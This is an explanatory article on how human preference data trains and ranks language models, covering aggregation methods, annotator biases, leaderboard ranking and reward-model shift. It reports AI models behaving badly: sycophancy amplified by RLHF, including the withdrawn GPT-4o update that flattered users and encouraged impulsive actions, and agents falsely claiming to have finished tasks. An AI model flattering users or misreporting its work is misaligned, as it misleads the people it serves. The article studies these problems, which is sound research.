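MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, sorts annotators into groups and fits a reward model $r_k$ to each group $k$. It then maximizes the average reward of whichever group does worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{k}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_k(x,y)\big]$$

This prevents a majority from outvoting a minority on everything. But comparisons do not reveal which group is worst off, because they measure only differences between responses. Take two groups with these scores:

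| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 5 |

The max-min policy gives A five-sixths of the time, which gives each group an average score of 0.83. Adding 2 to both of group 2's scores doesn't change that group's choices, but the max-min policy then always gives A. Adding 5 to both of group 1's scores instead makes it always give B. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of the groups' scores produces a ranking that doesn't depend on these arbitrary constants.

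A developer could set the zero point by measuring each group's gain over the starting model. But if that model gives A and B equally often, any change makes one of the groups worse off, so the max-min policy keeps the starting model. Max-min training may be most useful when most groups are already well served and one clearly is not. It can also let a very small group determine the policy for everyone, and it requires enough data from each group to train a separate reward model.

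The coffee study did not train for the worst-off group in this way. It measured each group against the best single policy for that group, which avoids favoring a group just because its members give low ratings.

### Why hidden types are a problem for DPO

Shirali and colleagues ask whether DPO can maximize average satisfaction when annotators belong to different types. DPO treats the votes as if one person had cast them all. Suppose two equally common types compare A with B. Satisfaction is 1 point higher with A for one type and 5 points higher with B for the other, so on average B leads by 2. If both types vote according to the Bradley–Terry formula, A gets 37% of the vote, and DPO converts that vote share to a lead of only 0.54 for B.

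More anonymous comparisons would not correct this. With two comparisons from each person, a developer can estimate how much the types of people differ and partly correct DPO's loss. An exact method requires a label from every type on every pair, and it uses only the pairs on which all the types agree.

In the example, both types choose A 0.5% of the time and both choose B 26.7% of the time. The ratio is $e^{-4}$, and dividing the exponent by the number of types gives −2, the correct average lead for A. This works because the probability of a unanimous vote is a product, and multiplying Bradley–Terry odds adds the score differences.

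However, the method discards 73% of the pairs. With ten types who are all close to indifferent, it would keep only about one pair in 500. Shirali and colleagues prove that direct methods cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types, any loss of the form they study can find the best policy only if it ignores split votes. This is a concern because Ali and colleagues got their smallest reduction in toxicity from training on unanimous ratings alone, although that dataset was also the smallest.

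The alternative is to fit a separate reward model for each type of annotator, average their scores, and train one policy on the result. This uses all the labels but gives up the simplicity of DPO. It also requires developers to know each annotator's type or infer it from several of that annotator's choices.

### One reward model per person

If developers knew what each person prefers, they could stop averaging preferences. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that a pooled reward serves an "average user" who may not exist. One person wants a short definition and another wants a long explanation with examples, and neither is wrong. Someone who differs from the majority on length, formality and technical detail gets responses that suit them poorly in all three respects.

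Personalization does not require building a complete model for every user. A common design learns a few shared reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_K$ and gives person $i$ their own weights:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, r_k(x,y)$$

Other systems train a small add-on to the language model for each person, or put a description of the person's preferences in the prompt. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalized systems on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized language tasks. Many of these tasks test whether a model can predict or imitate what a user wrote or chose before, so the gains are not direct evidence that people would be happier with a chatbot's answers.

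The most practical objection is that each person provides little data. Gârbacea replies that a few examples can be enough when users share common patterns. That is plausible if there are only a few types of user. Suppose there are two types, and each person makes the choice typical of their type 75% of the time. The majority of five comparisons would then identify the right type 90% of the time. But five comparisons could not determine twenty separate weights, and a new user has not made any comparisons yet.

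Preferences may also be too unstable to learn, as the three-day retest suggests. Gârbacea responds that some preferences, such as communication style, are fairly stable, while others should change with the situation, so systems need better models of both. But pooling still has an advantage, because random errors tend to cancel out across people. A personalized model has only one person's choices to average over, so it may treat the effects of a bad mood as a lasting preference. It may also learn to flatter the user.

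Finally, some decisions have to be shared. A city that publishes one medical leaflet has to give every reader the same dosage advice, and a user's request for help harming someone affects another person. Gârbacea accepts this and proposes "bounded personalization", in which tone, length and level of detail would adapt freely to the user, value-laden topics would need safeguards, and factual accuracy and protections for other people would be the same for everyone.

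Personalization can remove much of the conflict over style, but developers still need a rule for combining people's judgments about where personalization should stop. For example, people disagree about whether a chatbot should help design a video game about overthrowing the government, and also about whether that request is a matter of taste or of safety.

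## Do annotators reward agreement, length and polish?

Voting rules and personal reward models help when annotators have different biases, but they cannot correct a bias that nearly everyone shares. If most people slightly favor replies that agree with them, are long or look well organized, such replies will get higher fitted scores whether or not they are better.

### From a slight leaning to a habit

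Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. One reply agrees and the other corrects the mistake. If annotators choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry fit gives it a lead of $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or 0.20. RLHF then multiplies the policy's odds of agreeing by $e^{0.20/\beta}$. For a starting model that agrees 20% of the time, the results are:

| KL penalty strength $\beta$ | Policy agrees |
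|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 93% |

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general condition for when RLHF increases sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user where that is not warranted. Under the optimal policy, agreement with a false claim increases exactly when, among the starting model's replies, those that agree with the claim have a higher average $e^{r/\beta}$ than those that correct it. The starting model also matters, since one that agrees only 1% of the time would reach just 7% with $\beta = 0.1$.

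The exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores, so training can increase agreement even when corrections score better on average. Suppose one agreeing reply in ten is so reckless that annotators choose the correction 99% of the time, while the other nine still win 55% of their comparisons. Agreeing replies then score 0.28 less than the correction on average. With a very strong penalty ($\beta = 10$), the policy agrees slightly less than before. With $\beta = 0.1$, it agrees 63% of the time, almost always with one of the less reckless replies.

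Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with the reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on 30–40% of prompts. When they sampled several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, increasing the number of samples made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

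### What annotators reward

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. The same year, Singhal and colleagues found that chosen responses tended to be longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarizes later work, which found that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight preference for length, and that controlling for length substantially changes how models rank in public votes.

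Those studies tested features the researchers already suspected of influencing annotators. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues instead extracted the features from the data. They represented each response as a list of numbers and subtracted one list from the other in each pair. They then trained a small neural network to describe each difference using about four of 32 features. A language model put each feature into words, and a regression estimated how much the feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in word count fixed.

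In votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised a response's win rate by 19 percentage points, while refusing the request lowered it by 31. In Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries, optimistic framing that left out criticism raised the win rate by 12 points. In HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, uncertain or deflecting answers lowered it by 14 points. Reddit users favored a critical stance, but Community Alignment annotators disliked it.

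These are correlations, and a response with headings may also have better content. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, separated the two by rewriting responses to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. On average, the added feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with reward models' choices (+0.36).

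List formatting was an exception, since people favored it about as much as the reward models' scores did. The higher scores for jargon were harder to justify. In a sample of the models' training data, when only one of the two responses contained jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have learned a general preference for jargon from that slight advantage, but people rejected that preference when they saw the same answer with and without jargon.

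### Agreement in three datasets

Because agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model first judge whether each of the user's claims was valid, invalid, contested or in one of four other categories. The model then placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Telling a user that a link between vaccines and autism is "still debated" counts as implicit agreement with a false claim. In 92.9% of 99 test cases, the model matched experts' judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate.

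The researchers applied this method to about 42,000 examples from three datasets. The margins below are the share of pairs in which the chosen response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less so:

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
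| Margin, all claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Margin, contested moral claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Margin, invalid moral claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators prefer validation only weakly, and mostly where agreement is often appropriate. Some of this preference is clearly warranted, because in all three datasets the chosen responses were less likely to challenge a user who was right. When the researchers counted only inappropriate agreement, the margins shrank to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

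The conclusion fits Chatbot Arena less well, where the margin was larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. A weak preference can also have a large effect after training, as the 55% example shows. This part of the study examined labels but did not train a model on them, so it did not measure that effect.

### Why the datasets differ

The three projects collected preferences from different people in different ways. HH-RLHF workers chose the response they would find more helpful if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena visitors ask their own questions and vote for whichever answer they like. Community Alignment recruited people across several countries to study their values, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this may have led annotators to rely less on personal taste.

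Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who judge answers to their own prompts share the misconceptions in those prompts, so a correction looks to them like an error. This would fit Chatbot Arena, where people write their own prompts, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Community Alignment annotators also started their own conversations.

The datasets also differ in how their responses were generated. Chatbot Arena usually pairs two different models, whereas Community Alignment had one model write four answers reflecting diverse values, which helps to explain why the two responses were equally agreeable in 70% of its pairs. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 52% of the time in Community Alignment and 59% in each of the other datasets, so ties account for only part of the gap.

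Language and nationality probably aren't the main reasons for the gap. The overall margin in Community Alignment was just 0.7 points for conversations in English, and the margin on contested moral claims was 5 points among annotators in the United States. Differences in topic cannot fully explain the gap either, because it remains on contested moral claims alone. That leaves recruitment, instructions and how the responses were generated, all of which varied together.

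### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see the problem, and that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

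The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how reweighting signals can have this effect. Suppose flattery lowers a response's score by 0.3 points on the main signal and raises it by 0.5 on user ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, flattery lowers the total score by 0.14 points. If the main signal's weight drops to 60%, flattery raises the total by 0.02, and training starts to favor it.

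OpenAI did not catch the problem before release. Results on its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user signals. It later called this decision "the wrong call". The user trial could not independently check the thumbs-up data because it also measured what users liked in the moment.

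OpenAI's explanation is the company's own early assessment, and it does not isolate the effect of the ratings. It is still good evidence that favorable user feedback can accompany a change the developer considers harmful.

### Other sources of sycophancy

Most sycophancy may begin before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) studied three small open models with a released version from each stage of training. It tested whether the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, or protected users' self-image when giving advice. After learning to imitate example answers, but before preference training, the models were already about as sycophantic on average as the final versions. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

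Percentage points can understate the change when a model already agrees most of the time. Tülu 3 went from echoing 84.8% of users' opinions to 92.0%, which doubles its odds of agreeing. But sycophancy fell in four other comparisons, so it is not always amplified. Other models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so those answers may also carry the influence of earlier preference data. Either way, a developer who cleans only the preference data may leave much of the sycophancy in place.

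Personalization can make a model more sycophantic without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Placing the matching profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. It rose in all 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

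A profile of someone else made little difference. A long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, so extra text alone does not explain the effect. The users were synthetic and their profiles unusually clear, so the figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use.

### When people want length and warmth

Some apparent bias reflects what people actually like. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which two corrections for length made reward models worse at predicting preferences overall and more than doubled errors on prompts where annotators favored the longer response. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favored wordy answers to mathematics questions, while newer ones can overcorrect and penalize them.

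People also want different things. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment annotators prefer paragraphs to lists, although lists are much more popular overall. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

Warmth is harder to judge. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Social Sycophancy* that models offered emotional validation in 76% of replies to requests for personal advice, compared with 22% for people. The human rate may not be the right one, since someone upset may want more comfort than strangers online usually give. But the models also sided with the writer in 42% of posts, on average, where a Reddit community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Personal taste does little to justify this, because the advice also affects the other people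 in the dispute.

Annotators know whether a reply felt too long or too cold, so their choices are good evidence about length and tone. Those choices are less reliable evidence about agreement, because an annotator who believes a false claim usually cannot tell that a reply endorsing it is wrong.

### What reduces the bias?

Training a reward model on counterfactual pairs reduces its preference for features that do not make an answer better. Bharadwaj and colleagues added one of the five features to rejected responses and trained the model to prefer the original chosen response. On average, reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of test pairs after this training, down from 39.4%, and their performance on a general benchmark barely changed.

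Most of the gain came from vagueness and jargon. For flattery, disagreement between the reward models and people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the original models already favored flattering replies less often than people did and the new pairs pushed them further in that direction. This is a failure if the developer wants to match people's choices, but not if the aim is to discourage flattery.

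Developers can also relabel the examples that cause the problem. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs that most strongly showed voters choosing an unsafe answer over a refusal. A reward model trained on the relabeled data scored 46.2% on a safety test, compared with 8.9% using the original labels and 25% for random guessing. Its other scores did not fall significantly. The experiment concerned safety, so it does not show that relabeling would work as well for sycophancy.

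Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose checking how often annotators favor agreement with different kinds of claims, then reweighting the data. They have not tested this, and a hypothetical example suggests that it has a limit. Suppose 80% of claims are true, and annotators choose the agreeing reply 65% of the time for true claims and 45% for false ones. A reward model that cannot distinguish true claims from false ones learns that annotators choose agreement 61% of the time. Giving true and false claims equal weight lowers that rate only to 55%. Removing the preference for agreement would require giving false claims three-quarters of the weight, and the model would then stop rewarding agreement with true claims too.

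Another option is to subtract a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false claim. In the Great Wall example, a penalty of 0.20 would keep the policy's rate of agreement at 20%. Shapira and colleagues derive the penalty that prevents any increase in agreement while changing the trained policy as little as possible, but they have not tested it. The penalty also requires software that can reliably detect both the false claim and the response's agreement with it.

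Replacing people with AI judges does not avoid the problem. The judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the flattering response about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A judge's instructions can also encourage agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values likely to encourage agreement, such as empathy and social harmony, and had a language model write grading criteria for them. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

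A small model trained with criteria that emphasized these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favored the opposite values. For 20 values drawn at random, the effects went in both directions.

The contrast between Community Alignment and the other datasets suggests that instructions may affect what human annotators reward, but it does not isolate that effect. A direct test would be to give two groups the same pairs of responses and ask only one group to check the user's claim before choosing.

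## How well do preference votes rank AI models?

Developers and customers also use human comparisons to rank finished models. The best-known ranking comes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a public website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that visitors had cast more than 10 million votes by June 2026.

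### From a vote to a rating

On Arena, a visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two models chosen by the site, shown side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing the better answer, calling a tie or rejecting both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so people cannot judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out.

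The site's founders explain how they turn votes into a ranking in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). They fit a Bradley–Terry model that gives each AI model one score for all prompts, whereas a reward model scores every response separately. Because the site shows some pairs of models more often than others, each vote counts in inverse proportion to the chance of showing that pair. Arena reports the scores on a scale borrowed from chess, where the chance that model A beats model B depends on their ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$:

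$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A difference of 1 in Bradley–Terry score equals about 174 rating points. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 400 means winning 91%.

Top models are often much closer than that, and small gaps take many votes to detect. The last column below shows roughly how many direct votes between two models, ignoring ties, it takes for the 95% margin of error to shrink to the size of the gap:

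| Rating gap | Expected win rate | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 50 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 190 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 18,500 |

The full fit also uses each model's votes against other opponents, but the likely ranges of closely rated models still overlap. In a spring 2025 copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, a version of ChatGPT-4o had a rating of 1,406 from 4,080 votes, with a likely range of 1,399 to 1,416. Grok 3 had 1,404 from 11,601 votes, with a range of 1,399 to 1,410. Arena ranked both second, because a model's rank counts only the models whose whole range lies above its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly first with 1,440, but its 34-point lead over ChatGPT-4o implies that it would still lose to that model 45% of the time.

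### Do voters choose the better answer?

Chiang and colleagues checked the votes against the judgments of graduate students, who looked up facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. The students judged 160 comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and each of two weaker models. Voters agreed with the students 73–83% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 79% of the time for one pair of models and 90% for the other.

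The votes put the two models in the right order but understated the gap between them. GPT-4 Turbo beat Llama-2-13B in 81.2% of the votes, while the two experts preferred it in 89.4% and 86.9% of the same battles. On Arena's scale, that is a lead of about 250 points from the votes and about 370 and 330 from the experts. Chiang and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Such voting errors matter little when one model is far ahead, but they could reverse the order of two close models.

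The ranking also depends on what visitors ask. When an AI judged the answers, GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70B on 97% of prompts about programming games in Python but only 53% of prompts about movie recommendations. If more visitors asked for movie recommendations, the gap between the two ratings would shrink even though neither model had changed.

### Correcting for style

Annotators' liking for long, well-formatted answers affects these votes too. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group that then ran the site tried to separate style from substance by adding terms to the regression:

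$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' scores before conversion to rating points. The four $z$ terms measure how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages, and each $\gamma$ measures how much that difference affects votes. For length, $z$ is the difference divided by the total, then rescaled. Before rescaling, answers of 520 and 500 tokens (the word pieces that models read and write) differ by only 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33.

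Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of $z$ is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer that much longer gains the equivalent of 43 rating points and beats an equally good answer 56% of the time. (Movva and colleagues found a much larger effect of formatting in Arena votes, even with word count held fixed, but they measured formatting differently.)

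The correction moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th, while ChatGPT-4o stayed first. A later version, described in Arena's *Sentiment Control*, also corrected for emoji and emotional tone. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. With the new correction, Grok 3 ranked lower and Claude 3.7 ranked higher.

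These regressions cannot establish what caused a vote. An answer that shows its reasoning may be longer and more often right, and the correction would then remove credit the model deserved. LMSYS acknowledges this and proposed randomized trials to measure the effect of length directly. The uncorrected rating still better predicts which answer visitors will choose. The corrected rating is now the default view, where LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first as of late October 2026.

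### The Llama 4 episode

In early April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick took second place on Arena. Users were puzzled because the model they could download seemed worse than some that ranked below it. A likely reason, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality".

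Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the public version to the site. It said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that it was updating its own policies (quoted in Willison, 2025). Correcting for tone also lowered the customized version's rank, which suggests that its cheerful style had helped it.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

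Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions on Arena before the release of Llama 4. The researchers analyzed 2 million battles involving 243 models. Many of them worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena.

Private testing lets a company try several versions and release the one with the highest score. That score is likely to be too high even if all the versions are equally good, because every rating is partly luck. If the ratings have a standard deviation of $d$ points, the best of 10 will average $1.54d$ above the mean, the best of 27 about $2d$ and the best of 50 about $2.25d$.

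The dispute is largely about the size of $d$. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, which imply $d$ values of about 65 and 27. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That implies a $d$ of about 5, roughly the sampling error in a rating based on a few thousand votes. LMArena's estimate therefore fits versions whose ratings differ only by chance, and the part of a gain that comes from chance disappears as new votes arrive.

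Versions can also differ in how much voters like them, and new votes would not remove the advantage of a version they prefer. LMArena considers this advantage legitimate, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the version voters like best may just have the most appealing style, as the Llama 4 episode suggests.

Singh and colleagues also entered some of Cohere's models in pairs. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap. They do, and this means luck alone can move a model several places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a slightly larger gap than luck would usually explain. Measuring how much other companies gained in practice would require the scores of their versions, which are unpublished.

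LMArena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for. For companies that had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it promised to label scores as provisional until they had 2,000 new votes after release. LMArena had also emphasized that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison found that response disappointing because it did not address companies choosing the best of many versions.

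### Unequal access to votes and prompts

Developers whose models appear in more battles also get more user prompts to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles. The highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

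LMArena also disputed the paper's figure for open models, saying that their share was 40.9%, not 8.8%. Most of the gap arises because Singh and colleagues list fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from open-weight ones (29.7%). Together these make up 38.6%.

To find out what the data is worth, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of training data:

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
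|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

In Arena-Hard, an AI judge compares models' answers to 500 difficult prompts from Arena. The opponent in this experiment was Llama-3.1-8B. Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate on Arena-Hard but did not improve its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. LMArena points out that no human voted in this experiment, so it does not show how far the model would have risen on Arena itself.

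The researchers also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. Retiring models can distort the ranking when the mix of prompts changes. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A retired model that is good at Russian would not gain votes from that shift. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through such a change altered the final order. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

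### A ranking that became a business

Arena launched a paid service called AI Evaluations in September 2025. It uses visitors' feedback to give AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform. Its annualized revenue reached $100 million by June 2026. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

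Arena therefore sells services to the kind of company it ranks, which gives it a financial reason to keep large developers satisfied. This conflict of interest is not evidence that paying raises a model's rank. In its 2025 reply, LMArena denied favoring large labs and said those labs tested more models because they built more. In its October 2026 funding announcement, it said the world needs a neutral third party to test AI and that it is taking on this role. Outsiders could check its neutrality more easily if Arena published every pre-release score and how often it shows each customer's models.

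Besides collecting preference votes, Arena now measures factual accuracy and how well AI agents carry out tasks such as coding and document analysis. It released an Alignment Index with the October announcement. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, the index checks whether a model takes actions the user did not request, attributes statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claims to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

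Evaluating agents requires such measures because an agent can falsely claim success. A user who sees its confident final message may vote for it without checking the files the agent was supposed to change.

### Do votes predict usefulness at work?

People usually vote soon after reading an answer, but they may not learn whether it was useful until they run the code or a colleague checks the figures. Chiang and colleagues expected Chatbot Arena's users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, whose prompts may differ from those of ordinary workers. When Singh and colleagues studied the site, it limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out long contracts and reports.

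Some newer sites collect votes on specific kinds of work. In Copilot Arena, programmers compare suggestions inside their code editors, and in SciArena, users compare answers to questions about the scientific literature. *DSArena* (2026) covers whole data science projects, in which an AI agent processes data, builds a model and writes a report. It records people's blind votes and their reasons, along with objective features of the agent's work and the finished report. Comparing those votes with whether each analysis was correct would be most useful, since a polished report can contain a serious mistake.

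There is little direct evidence linking votes to results at work. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labeled data, rechecked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. At face value, this would make the votes no better than coin flips. That is hard to reconcile with the 73–83% agreement that Chiang and colleagues found, although the models in their study differed more in quality. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in showing that free votes are unreliable.

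A company choosing a model can reasonably use Arena ratings to make a shortlist. It should base the final choice on a test with its own tasks, scored by whether the model did the work correctly and how much correction the work needed.

### Can AI judges replace the voters?

Developers often use a language model as the judge because it is faster and cheaper than asking people. In the test by Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 75.6% of the time and with the experts 76–81% of the time, so it agreed with the experts about as often as the voters did. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between model rankings on Arena and on Arena-Hard, which uses an AI judge.

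A judge can rank models well despite many wrong verdicts, because random errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of prompts. However, any biases the judge shares with voters will remain. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a 2025 study, found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. A judge could therefore agree with voters partly because it has the same biases.

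Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found another weakness. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult prompts, for example by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every user instead of only inactive ones. A language model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with simulated user feedback about the error and once without. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints from chatbot conversations.

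They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check whether each revision had fixed the problem. Separately, the same model compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. The last column covers only the cases in which the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the other one did not:

| Reviser and type of problem | Fixed with feedback | Fixed without feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
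| Large model, planted errors | 95.6% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
| Small model, planted errors | 77.9% | 42.7% | 80.9% |
| Large model, real complaints | 89% | 70% | 34% |
| Small model, real complaints | 53% | 26% | 54% |

Across all cases, the judge favored the revisions made without feedback in three of the four settings, even though those revisions fixed the problem less often. The exception was the small model with planted errors. For the large model with planted errors, the judge preferred the revision made without feedback 37.8% of the time and the one made with feedback 27.2% of the time, and called the rest ties.

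One explanation is that a judge cannot credit the correction of an error it does not notice. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by having the large reviser judge the small one's answers. It picked the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it had corrected the same error without help, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback.

The results for planted errors are more reliable than those for real complaints. When people checked a sample of the verdicts on whether an error had been fixed, chance-corrected agreement was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints, which makes the 34% in particular doubtful. Even so, developers who rely on AI judges could wrongly conclude that user feedback is useless, and the paper argues that some earlier studies made this mistake.

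## Does a reward model work outside the data it was trained on?

Developers use a reward model almost entirely on responses no annotator has seen. An error the reward model misses does more harm in training than in a ranking, because the policy learns to repeat it.

The data a reward model is used on can differ from the data it was trained on, which researchers call a distribution shift. Users may send different prompts, or the responses may come from a different model. The subject or the whole dataset may differ, as may the labelers and their instructions. Training a policy against the reward model also changes the responses, since it pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest.

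### New prompts and new responses

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, changed the prompts and the responses separately. They took a small public reward model and tested it on pairs of English summaries that people had compared. They then machine-translated the original texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German:

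| Text to summarize | Summaries | Accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Translating the summaries lowered the model's accuracy by 6.6 points, or about 30% of its advantage over guessing, while translating the prompts lowered it by only 2 points. Some of the loss may come from the translation itself, because people had judged the English summaries and a clumsy translation can make them harder to tell apart.

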